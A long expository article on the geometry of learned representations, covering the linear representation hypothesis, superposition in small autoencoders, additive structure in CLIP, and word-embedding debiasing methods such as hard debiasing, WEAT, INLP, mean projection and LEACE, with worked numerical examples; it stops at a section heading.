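An inner product assigns a number to each pair of vectors, and these numbers determine lengths and angles. The dot product is the usual choice, but uᵀMv is also an inner product for any symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training a language model doesn't determine which inner product to use.

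Such a model turns the preceding text x into a vector λ(x) and has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. It predicts y with a probability proportional to

exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

so the predictions depend only on dot products between a text vector and a word vector. One can multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by the transpose of A's inverse, and no prediction changes. But the angles between word vectors generally do.

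For example, suppose that changing a word's gender moves its vector by (1, 0) and changing its language moves it by (0, 1), so the two directions are perpendicular. Now let A turn each word vector (p, q) into (p + q, q), and turn each text vector (a, b) into (a, b − a) to compensate. The gender direction is still (1, 0), but the language direction is now (1, 1), 45 degrees away. The text vector's dot product with the gender direction is still a, and its dot product with the language direction is still b, since a + (b − a) = b.

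These two networks make identical predictions, but projecting out gender affects them differently. In the original network, it leaves the language vector unchanged. In the transformed one, it turns the language vector from (1, 1) into (0, 1), which corresponds to (−1, 1) in the original coordinates, so the edit has mixed gender into the language vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. If these two networks count as the same, the right angle between gender and language is a product of the coordinates.

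To choose an inner product, Park and colleagues start from meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. Separable concepts, they propose, should be perpendicular. They also assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one separable concept says little about the other. This leads them to

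⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Using this rule is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which means rescaling them until they vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products. The choice isn't unique. The assumptions leave as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues picked the simplest setting.

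Drawing words from the vocabulary rather than from running text matters here because, if French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained on texts could learn to use gender as a clue to the language. A direction computed from pairs such as "king" and "roi" would not pick up this correlation.

Park and colleagues found that separable concepts in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular under this inner product, but this supports the theory less than it seems to. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already almost perpendicular (in 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/64 in magnitude), and the survey notes that whitening can also make random vectors nearly orthogonal. A cosine near zero is therefore little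 evidence that two concepts are separate, though a large one does need an explanation. The theory also covers only a language model's last layer, while researchers usually find the clearest linear directions in the middle layers.

### Superposition in a small autoencoder

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, and networks often need more. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions from which to predict more than 128,000 different tokens. Elhage and colleagues call the storage of more features than dimensions superposition. It works because a large space contains a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular, but it causes interference. With unit vectors v, reading feature j from h by a dot product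 gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all other features i. Every active feature that isn't perpendicular to vⱼ distorts the reading.

To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input x lists the strengths of n features. The network multiplies it by a matrix W to get m numbers, with m smaller than n, and reconstructs

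x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between the directions. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features and ignores the rest. With it, and with features that are mostly zero, the network stores more than m.

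The best arrangement for three equally important, sparse features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between directions and dot products of −½. A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes that each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others, and that all stored directions have length 1.

If only the first feature is on, WᵀWx = (1, −½, −½), and the ReLU restores (1, 0, 0) exactly. If the first two are on, the result is (½, ½, −1), which becomes (½, ½, 0), a squared error of ½. If all three are on, their vectors cancel and the error is 3. The expected error is

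3p²(1 − p) × ½ + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The network could instead put two features in opposite directions on one axis and give the third feature the other axis. It then fails only when both of the paired features are on, which gives an expected error of 2p². Or it could store two features perfectly and always output the average for the third, which gives an expected error of p(1 − p).

| Arrangement | p = 0.1 | p = 1/3 | p = 0.5 |
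|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.017 | 0.222 | 0.563 |
| Opposite pair and one separate | 0.020 | 0.222 | 0.500 |
| Two stored, one dropped | 0.090 | 0.222 | 0.250 |

All three have the same loss at p = 1/3. Below that, the triangle has the lowest loss, and above it, dropping a feature does. Elhage and colleagues found similar abrupt switches in trained networks as they varied sparsity and importance.

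Correlations between features change which angles are best. Suppose now that the first two features often occur together and the third never occurs with either. The triangle gives an error of ½ each time the first two coincide. Placing the first two at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the third at (−0.71, −0.71) removes the error entirely. When the first two are on, the network computes (1, 1, −1.41), and the ReLU restores (1, 1, 0). When only the third is on, the network computes (−0.71, −0.71, 1), and the ReLU restores (0, 0, 1).

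The trained autoencoders likewise made co-occurring features perpendicular where there was room, and gave opposite directions to features that never co-occur. With less room, they placed co-occurring features side by side. With still less, they merged a pair a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and no longer represented the difference between them.

### Correlations in real text

Those features were synthetic, with simple correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on the words of Wikipedia articles. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common ones such as prepositions, appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples with realistic correlations, and the true features are known because they are the words themselves.

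Interference between features can help when the features are correlated. If two words always occur together, a network with only one dimension to store them can give each a weight of about 0.71, so that every entry of WᵀW is ½. When both words are present, each gets ½ from itself and ½ from the other, and the reconstruction is exact. The squared weights sum to 1, whereas storing the two words separately would require a sum of 2. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours shared directions.

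The trained network used "December" in this way to reconstruct "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it at 0.2 instead of 1. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation examples that contained "Christmas". "Beatles" depended on its context even more, and the network hardly reconstructed it when it appeared alone. The ReLU and a negative bias kept the network from outputting such a word when the input contained only the words that usually appear with it.

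The months formed a circle because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. No two of the twelve directions were perpendicular, yet a purely linear decoder could recover the months almost perfectly, explaining 98% of their variance. This weakens one argument against the linear representation hypothesis, because a circle of months can arise from compressing twelve features that each have their own direction.

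Elhage and colleagues saw co-occurring features become perpendicular, while here they lie close together. The results are compatible because the arrangement depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a synthetic test by Prieto and colleagues, twelve features correlated in a cycle formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and perpendicular directions when it had twelve. In the text data, related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. Adding weight decay at 800 dimensions brought the clusters back.

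A word can also lie among sensible neighbours when the network barely stores it. Prieto and colleagues looked only at words for which the reconstruction explained less than 30% of the variance, and these still clustered by meaning. With 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups, even though the network could only partially reconstruct many of them. The researchers attribute this to the network placing a rare word along directions it shares with words that usually appear with it, without using capacity for the word itself. If the same happens in larger models, a direction computed for a rare attribute may consist mostly of features correlated with that attribute, and checking that its nearest neighbours are plausible wouldn't detect this.

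This model ignores word order and is far simpler than a language model, but a small transformer trained on the same text also produced the clusters and the circle. Not all such shapes come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, using data with no correlations between the cities. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because the task required their coordinates.

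### The same data give the same angles

If correlations determine the angles between features, networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar angles. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a network that had to store seven classes in two dimensions and name the class with the most evidence in its input. They trained it repeatedly under three conditions and compared the angles between class directions across 45 pairs of runs.

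With uncorrelated inputs, the angles varied widely from run to run. When inputs were coupled so that the evidence for two classes always appeared together, the directions in each pair became perpendicular, but the coupling did not fix the rest of the arrangement. When all the classes were correlated in a cycle, so that each tended to appear with its neighbours, the classes took the same cyclic order in every run, and the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation.

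Image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs also learn similar arrangements of class directions across runs. For the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the pattern of cosine similarities between class directions correlated at 0.80 or more between runs, and at 0.99 when only two dimensions were available. Similar classes, such as "cat" and "dog", had closer directions. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed is therefore unlikely to separate two properties that overlap.

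### Additive structure in CLIP

In CLIP, one can compute the parts of a prompt by averaging. Trager and colleagues approximate the embedding of a prompt that combines a label with a context, such as a bird with a background, as

u(label, context) ≈ u₀ + u_label + u_context

Here u₀ is the mean over all combinations. The label vector is the mean of all prompts with that label, minus u₀, and the context vector is defined the same way. Trager and colleagues call these vectors "ideal words" because they needn't match the embedding of any actual word.

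The sum is exact only under a condition on the probabilities that CLIP assigns. CLIP scores a prompt against an image v through exp(u·v), and the exponential turns a sum of vectors into a product:

exp(u₀·v) × exp(u_label·v) × exp(u_context·v)

One factor depends on the label and the other on the context, so label and context are independent once the image is fixed. This can hold even if they are strongly correlated across images. For example, most waterbirds may appear on water, but the bird and the background are both visible in any one picture.

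MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different conditions, has 115 attributes and 245 objects, which make 28,175 possible pairs. Trager and colleagues replaced the embeddings of all the pairs with approximations built from 360 ideal words, and CLIP's accuracy at naming the right pair rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. But on a dataset of shoes, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

With this decomposition, we can also debias a classifier built from prompts simply by averaging the embeddings of "waterbird" paired with each kind of background, so that the context vectors cancel.

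| Dataset | Prompts | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Original | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| Waterbirds | Averaged over backgrounds | 88.0% | 64.6% |
| CelebA | Original | 87.6% | 72.8% |
| CelebA | Averaged over genders | 85.5% | 83.9% |

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy almost disappears on CelebA, but a 23-point gap remains on Waterbirds. One possible reason is that the label and background vectors that add up to an embedding may not be perpendicular. Suppose the vector for "waterbird" is (1, 0.5), and the backgrounds are (0, 1) for water and (0, −1) for land. A waterbird's embedding is then (1, 1.5) on water and (1, −0.5) on land. Averaging the two cancels the backgrounds and gives (1, 0.5), which still points partly towards water.

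### What removal does to a correlated property

Overlap of this kind limits what a projection can do. Let b and g be unit vectors for the bird and the background, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and let an embedding be x = s·b + t·g. Its dot product with g is t + 0.6s. Projecting out g subtracts all of this, including the part that comes from the bird, and leaves

s(b − 0.6g)

Removing the background also shortens the bird's contribution to 0.8 times its original length and turns it 37 degrees away from b. A classifier that reads the bird along b used to give a score of s + 0.6t and now gives 0.64s. The score falls from 1.6 to 0.64 for a waterbird on water (s = t = 1) and rises from 0.4 to 0.64 for a waterbird on land (s = 1, t = −1). The rare group gains because the background no longer lowers its score, but the signal from the bird is 36% weaker. Retraining the classifier can compensate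 by scaling the signal up, but this also scales up any noise along the same direction.

The damage grows with the overlap. At a cosine of 0.2, the bird's contribution keeps 98% of its length. At a cosine of 1, the network has merged the two properties, and the bird's contribution disappears along with the background. Other features that overlap with g also shift. For example, removing the direction for "December" in the Wikipedia autoencoder would also weaken "Christmas".

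A different inner product, under which b and g are perpendicular, avoids this loss. The projection then subtracts only t·g and leaves s·b whole, which makes it oblique in ordinary coordinates. It requires knowing b, the property to protect, as well as g. The remaining s·b still has an ordinary dot product of 0.6s with g, so a probe that reads the background along g will respond to the bird.

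## Projecting out a bias direction in word embeddings

Removing the gender direction from every word would also remove it from words such as "queen" and "father", whose meanings include gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore divided the vocabulary into gender-specific and neutral words, and their algorithm, hard debiasing, removes the direction only from the neutral ones. It does this almost perfectly. But in a test published three years later, stereotypes remained after debiasing because they also affect the distances between neutral words.

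### Neutralize and equalize

Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words out of 26,377 common words. They trained a linear classifier on this list and ran it over the full vocabulary of 3 million words, which brought the total to 6,449. The classifier was far from reliable, with an F-score of 0.63 in cross-validation. A perfect score is 1, and the score falls both when the classifier misses gender-specific words and when it flags neutral ones. They treated every word not on the final list as neutral.

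The first step, neutralizing, projects the gender direction g out of each neutral word w and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The double bars stand for length. This step isn't enough to make "babysit" equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words also differ in ways that have nothing to do with g. The second step, equalizing, gives both members of such a pair the same position outside the gender direction and opposite positions along it. Let μ be the mean of the pair and let ν = μ − (μ·g)g be the part of the mean that is perpendicular to g. The new vectors are

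ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

and the word that was further towards the female end gets the plus sign, if g points that way. The square root makes both vectors one unit long.

In a two-dimensional example, "female" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "male" is at (0.28, 0.96), where the first coordinate is gender and the second is everything else. Both lie on the female side, as they do in the real embedding. The neutral word "nurse" is at (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity is 0.96 to "female" and 0.80 to "male". Neutralizing moves "nurse" to (0, 0.6), and rescaling moves it to (0, 1). The mean of the pair is (0.44, 0.88), so ν = (0, 0.88), and the new gender coordinates have size √(1 − 0.7744), or about 0.475. Equalizing puts "female" at (0.475, 0.88) and "male" at (−0.475, 0.88), so "nurse" now has a similarity of 0.88 to each. In two dimensions, every neutral word would end up at (0, 1) or (0,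 −1), but in the real embedding neutral words can still differ in the 299 remaining dimensions.

The algorithm must measure each word's gender from the middle of the pair. The original signs for "male" and "female" are both positive, so keeping them would give the two words the same vector. Equalizing can also exaggerate a difference. In this example, the gap along the gender axis grows from 0.32 to 0.95. Equalizing also erases useful distinctions. A language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", but the equalized vectors no longer capture the fact that only "grandfather" has this meaning.

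Bolukbasi and colleagues offered soft debiasing for such cases. It applies a single linear map T to all words, chosen to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

The columns of W are all the word vectors, the columns of N are the neutral ones, and B is the gender direction. The first term adds up the squared changes in the dot products between words, and the second adds up the squared dot products between neutral words and the gender direction. When λ is very large, soft debiasing has the same effect on neutral words as neutralizing them. In the experiments, which used λ = 0.2, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes than hard debiasing. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) instead describes a tool that lets the user set the strength of hard debiasing for each group of words.

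Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, instead projected the gender direction out of every word, with no word list and no equalizing. This makes "he" and "she" near-synonyms. They reported that it removes bias better than hard debiasing. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, objected that it can also break appropriate analogies, such as the one between king and queen. Whether to use this method depends on the application, since a translation program needs to distinguish "he" from "she" but a program that ranks job applicants doesn't.

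### Direct and indirect bias

To measure how far neutral words lean towards one gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias as

(1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where the sum runs over the set N of neutral words. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with g counts in full, however slight, and at c = 1 the measure is the average absolute cosine. For 327 occupations, the direct bias with c = 1 was 0.08. That isn't much in absolute terms, since random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.046.

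But the occupations' lean toward "she" or "he" is systematic. Ten crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions along the she–he direction. The positions also agreed closely (0.81) with those in GloVe, an embedding built by a different algorithm from a different body of text.

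Two neutral words can also be similar because both lean the same way. Indirect bias is the share of their similarity that disappears with the gender direction:

β(w, v) = (w·v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w·v)

Here w⊥ and v⊥ are the two vectors after the projection. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) overlap only in their first coordinate. If that coordinate is gender, their similarity falls from 0.36 to 0 and β is 1. In the news embedding, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". For "pitcher" and "softball", the figure is −1%, as expected for two words that are related regardless of gender.

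Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a program to find pairs of words whose vector difference is as parallel as possible to "she" minus "he". Ten crowd workers judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. Of the top 150 pairs, at least half of the workers judged that 29, such as sewing–carpentry, reflected a stereotype and that 72, such as queen–king, were appropriate. Hard debiasing reduced the stereotyped share from 19% to 6% and kept about as many appropriate analogies. Scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogy changed by no more than 0.4 points.

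The analogy result is weaker evidence about stereotypes in general than it seems. After equalizing, the difference between "she" and "he" lies entirely along g. The difference between two neutralized words is perpendicular to g, so the search scores every such pair at zero, whatever other stereotypes the embedding contains. The evidence on indirect bias was a single example, the axis from football to softball. Near the softball end, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress", although "bookkeeper" stayed in the top five.

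### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, doesn't require a gender direction. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it from a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, by their similarity to two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words about careers and words about family. For a single word w, the association is

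s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is the mean of s over X minus the mean of s over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. The p-value is computed by randomly splitting the target words into two sets of equal size many times and finding the fraction of splits whose difference in means is larger than the original.

In a GloVe embedding, male names were more strongly associated with careers, and female names with family, with an effect size of 1.81 out of a possible 2. Male terms were also closer to mathematics (1.06) and science (1.24) than to the arts. Such associations partly reflect facts about the world. The gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States.

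Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT can give misleading results. With one target word on each side, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two associations, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, even if the difference is tiny. The choice of attribute words can also reverse the result. With "masculine" and "feminine", "door" comes out as significantly more male than "curtain", but with "man" and "woman" it comes out as significantly more female. A vector's length also depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by length, so a neutral word can appear biased merely because "male" and "female" occur unequally often in the training text. Longer word lists reduce the first problem, but a WEAT score still depends on the choice of about eight words per set.

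### What survived hard debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether hard debiasing had removed the bias or only one sign of it. They ranked the neutral words by their position along the he–she direction in the original embedding and took the 500 at each end. They then split the debiased vectors for these words into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance without using labels. The groups matched the words' original gender bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

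A second experiment used the 2,500 most biased words at each end of the bias direction. A nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel) was trained on 1,000 of these words and tested on the other 4,000. It recovered the original lean of 88.9% of the test words after debiasing, compared with 98.3% before debiasing and 50% for guessing. The classifier had not seen the test words, so the debiased vectors must still share patterns that distinguish the two groups.

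They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original lean. The table includes their results for GN-GloVe, an embedding by Zhao and colleagues that concentrates gender in the last coordinate during training so that users can delete that coordinate.

| Test | Original embedding | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
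|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of clusters with original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of nonlinear classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

WEAT gave a similar result. After hard debiasing, Gonen and Goldberg still found significant associations of male and female first names with family and career, with arts and mathematics, and with arts and science, although the last was borderline (p = 0.047).

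The explanation is that a projection along one direction barely changes most distances. For two words x and y, the squared distance splits into a part along g and a part perpendicular to it:

‖x − y‖² = (x·g − y·g)² + ‖x⊥ − y⊥‖²

Neutralizing removes only the gender part of the squared distance between two words. Suppose that x leans 0.2 towards female, y leans 0.2 towards male, and their cosine similarity is 0.2. Their squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the gender part is 0.4² = 0.16, so the projection removes a tenth of the squared distance. With a lean of 0.08 each, the average for occupations, it removes 1.6%. Two words that lean equally far to the same side, as "nurse" and "receptionist" might, don't move apart before rescaling. After neutralizing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it keeps its old neighbours, most of which are also stereotypically female.

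Not all of this is clearly bias. The most female-leaning words in the experiment included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning ones included "rookie" and "training camp". A good embedding should group words about clothing or sport regardless of their gender associations. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) likewise pointed out that "chemist" can count as male by its neighbours just because it is close to other scientific words. So the 92.5% figure does not measure how much prejudice remains. But Gonen and Goldberg were concerned with how later software could use the vectors. A program trained on past hiring decisions can learn to prefer applicants whose résumés contain stereotypically male words, and it can generalize from some of these words to others without encountering "he" or "she".

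Ethayarajh and colleagues gave a theoretical account of what the projection does guarantee. Embeddings such as GloVe approximately factor a table of how strongly words occur together, so that the dot product of a word's vector with another word's context vector gives one entry of the table. They call a word unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its entries for the two are equal. If the factorization is exact and context vectors are proportional to word vectors, this is the same as

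w·(man − woman) = 0

which is what a projection achieves. Under these conditions, projecting is equivalent to training on a text in which the word has no preference for either one. The guarantee requires removing every direction spanned by the pairs, not only their first principal component, and leaving vectors at their original lengths. Hard debiasing as published did neither. Even then, the guarantee covers only the pairs used. "Policewoman" minus "policeman" may point in another direction than "woman" minus "man", and the projection leaves that difference in place.

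### Removing more principal components

If removing one component isn't enough, one could remove several. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) tried this on GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText embeddings. They computed the principal components of the differences between gendered word pairs, then removed the first one, the first two, and so on. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%.

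Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero, and it stayed there as more components were removed. WEAT scores fell more slowly and irregularly, sometimes rising, and the pattern differed between embeddings. With each additional component removed, words moved further from their original positions and kept fewer of their original neighbours. Removing any single component on its own did not have a strong effect on WEAT scores.

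Two of these results follow almost directly from the definitions. Direct bias is a projection on the gender direction, and the first component is the usual estimate of that direction, so removing it has to eliminate most direct bias. The distance a word moves is the square root of the sum of its squared components along the removed directions, so it can't shrink as more directions are removed. The WEAT result is more informative. Kresin and colleagues conclude that associative bias is spread over many dimensions. Their data would also fit another explanation, that part of the bias lies outside the space spanned by the gendered pairs, where removing more of these components can't affect it. In either case, removing more components of differences such as "she" minus "he" is a poor way to remove stereotypes.

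The method has also done poorly on embeddings of whole documents. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), removing principal components to hide a document's source or language somewhat improved results on the target tasks, but less consistently than LEACE, a newer method. It also strongly reduced scores on a general benchmark for text embeddings.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues responded to the 2019 findings by learning the directions from labelled words instead of choosing pairs by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the attribute and projects the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary out of every embedding. It repeats these steps until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues later used the same method on BERT.

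The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is zero, which is what the projection leaves. Each new normal is perpendicular to the earlier ones, because the data no longer vary along those. With unit normals u₁ to uₙ, the whole procedure therefore amounts to a single orthogonal projection:

P = I − u₁u₁ᵀ − u₂u₂ᵀ − … − uₙuₙᵀ

For an attribute with two values, every round removes one dimension.

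The earlier example with lopsided noise shows why one round may not be enough. The best classifier's normal in that example was about 44 degrees from the property's true direction, (1, 0). Projecting out this normal leaves the data on a line along which the two group means are still 0.7 standard deviations apart. A new probe can classify 64% of inputs correctly, so INLP needs a second round, which in two dimensions leaves nothing. Projecting out (1, 0), the direction of the difference between the means, would have removed the property in one step and kept the other coordinate.

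Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They ran 35 rounds on the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing the ten differences between Bolukbasi and colleagues' hand-picked word pairs. Both methods had removed ten directions, so INLP's advantage must come from which directions it removes. The pairs define gender through words such as "she" and "he", whereas INLP also uses thousands of words that only lean male or female.

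INLP also passed most of the tests that hard debiasing had failed. The overlap score between K-means clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%, and the three WEAT associations with names were no longer significant. But the correlation between a profession's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) later found that INLP weakened the association between gender and stereotypically female adjectives more than the other methods it compared, but the association remained significant.

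Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to representations of whole biographies from Bias in Bios, then retrained the occupation classifier. The gap in the table is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicts their occupation, combined across occupations as a root mean square.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
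|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

INLP halved the gap for both kinds of embedding but lowered accuracy by five to six points. For BERT, it involved training 300 linear classifiers in a 768-dimensional space.

INLP reduces accuracy more when the attribute it removes is correlated with the task. In another experiment, the task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the attribute was whether its author wrote African American or Standard American English. When each group wrote half of the tweets in both classes, INLP reduced accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss is expected, because the classifier could no longer use dialect to predict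 sentiment. But 67% is well below the 75% it reached on balanced data, so INLP had removed information about sentiment too.

### What the extra projections cost

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments with mean projection, which removes the difference between the two group means in a single projection. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on male- and female-leaning words to 50.6%, a level INLP took 14 rounds to reach. Ravfogel and colleagues had taken the number of rounds as evidence that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but it reflects how INLP finds its directions more than how many directions gender occupies. A support vector machine's normal depends mainly on the words nearest the boundary, so removing it can leave most of the two groups separated.

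The extra rounds also disturb unrelated words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words, 120 in all. INLP changed 43 of them and mean projection changed 8. For 22 first names, INLP replaced 56 of 66 neighbours, and 46 of the new ones weren't regularly spelled names.

INLP raised the correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999, a word similarity benchmark, from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 random projections, the correlation averaged 0.478 over 500 runs, close to the INLP score. Random projections had a similar effect on WEAT. The later rounds of INLP therefore seem to help by reducing the number of dimensions rather than by removing subtler traces of gender. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few of them can pull a group's mean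 away from most of its members.

INLP does the most damage when the attribute has many values, because it then removes several directions per round. This affected the test by Elazar and colleagues in which removing grammatical dependency labels from BERT did about as much harm as removing random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with methods that remove fewer directions. In their run, INLP used 779 projections, more than BERT's 768 dimensions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections lowered it further, to 4.7%. Mean projection needed only 41 projections, one for each label, and left accuracy at 79.5%, while 41 random projections left it at 94.0%. With the smaller edit, one can attribute the drop to the loss of grammatical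 information, which was impossible with INLP.

INLP is still widely used. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning either alternative, and *C²U in RAG* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from document-retrieval systems, includes it as a baseline.

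## Removing everything a linear classifier can read

Mean projection removed gender from word embeddings in one step, where INLP needed 14 rounds. One step can be enough because a single projection can make the mean embeddings of two groups equal. Embeddings give linear predictors no advantage, in a precise sense, in predicting a two-valued attribute exactly when those means are equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved this in *LEACE* and derived the edit that equalises the means with the least change to the embeddings.

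### Linear guardedness and equal means

A linear predictor computes a score w·x + b from an embedding x, and a loss function measures how badly the score fits the true attribute. When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they called embeddings linearly guarded if no linear classifier is right more often than one that always guesses the attribute's most common value. Belrose and colleagues instead call embeddings linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no choice of w and b gives a lower expected loss than the best constant score. A loss is convex if the average of the losses at several scores is never lower than the loss at the average score. Squared error, logistic loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex.

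To show that equal means imply guardedness, suppose that all groups share the mean m, and take any linear predictor. By convexity, the average loss within group z is at least the loss at the group's average score. This is Jensen's inequality:

average of L(w·x + b, z) over group z ≥ L(w·m + b, z)

The right-hand side is the loss of the constant score w·m + b in that group. The inequality holds in every group, so the constant's loss over all the data is no higher than the predictor's.

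For the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant. This must then be true for logistic loss in particular. Let z be 1 or 0, and let π be the share of inputs with z = 1. The best constant predicts the probability π for every input. Because no other w does better than w = 0, the slope of the expected loss with respect to w must be zero there. For a single input, the slope of logistic loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus z, so the slope with respect to w is the average of (π − z)x. Inputs with z = 1 contribute −π(1 − π)m₊ to this average, and inputs with z = 0 contribute π(1 − π)m₋, which gives

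−π(1 − π)(m₊ − m₋) = 0

Both groups contain some inputs, so π(1 − π) isn't zero and the means must be equal.

The left-hand side is the negative of the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, so guardedness is also equivalent to every coordinate having zero covariance with the attribute. The same reasoning works for an attribute with more than two values if each value has its own 0-or-1 label. Guardedness is also equivalent to every linear score having the same average in every group, a fairness criterion known as statistical parity.

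### Mean projection and spectral removal

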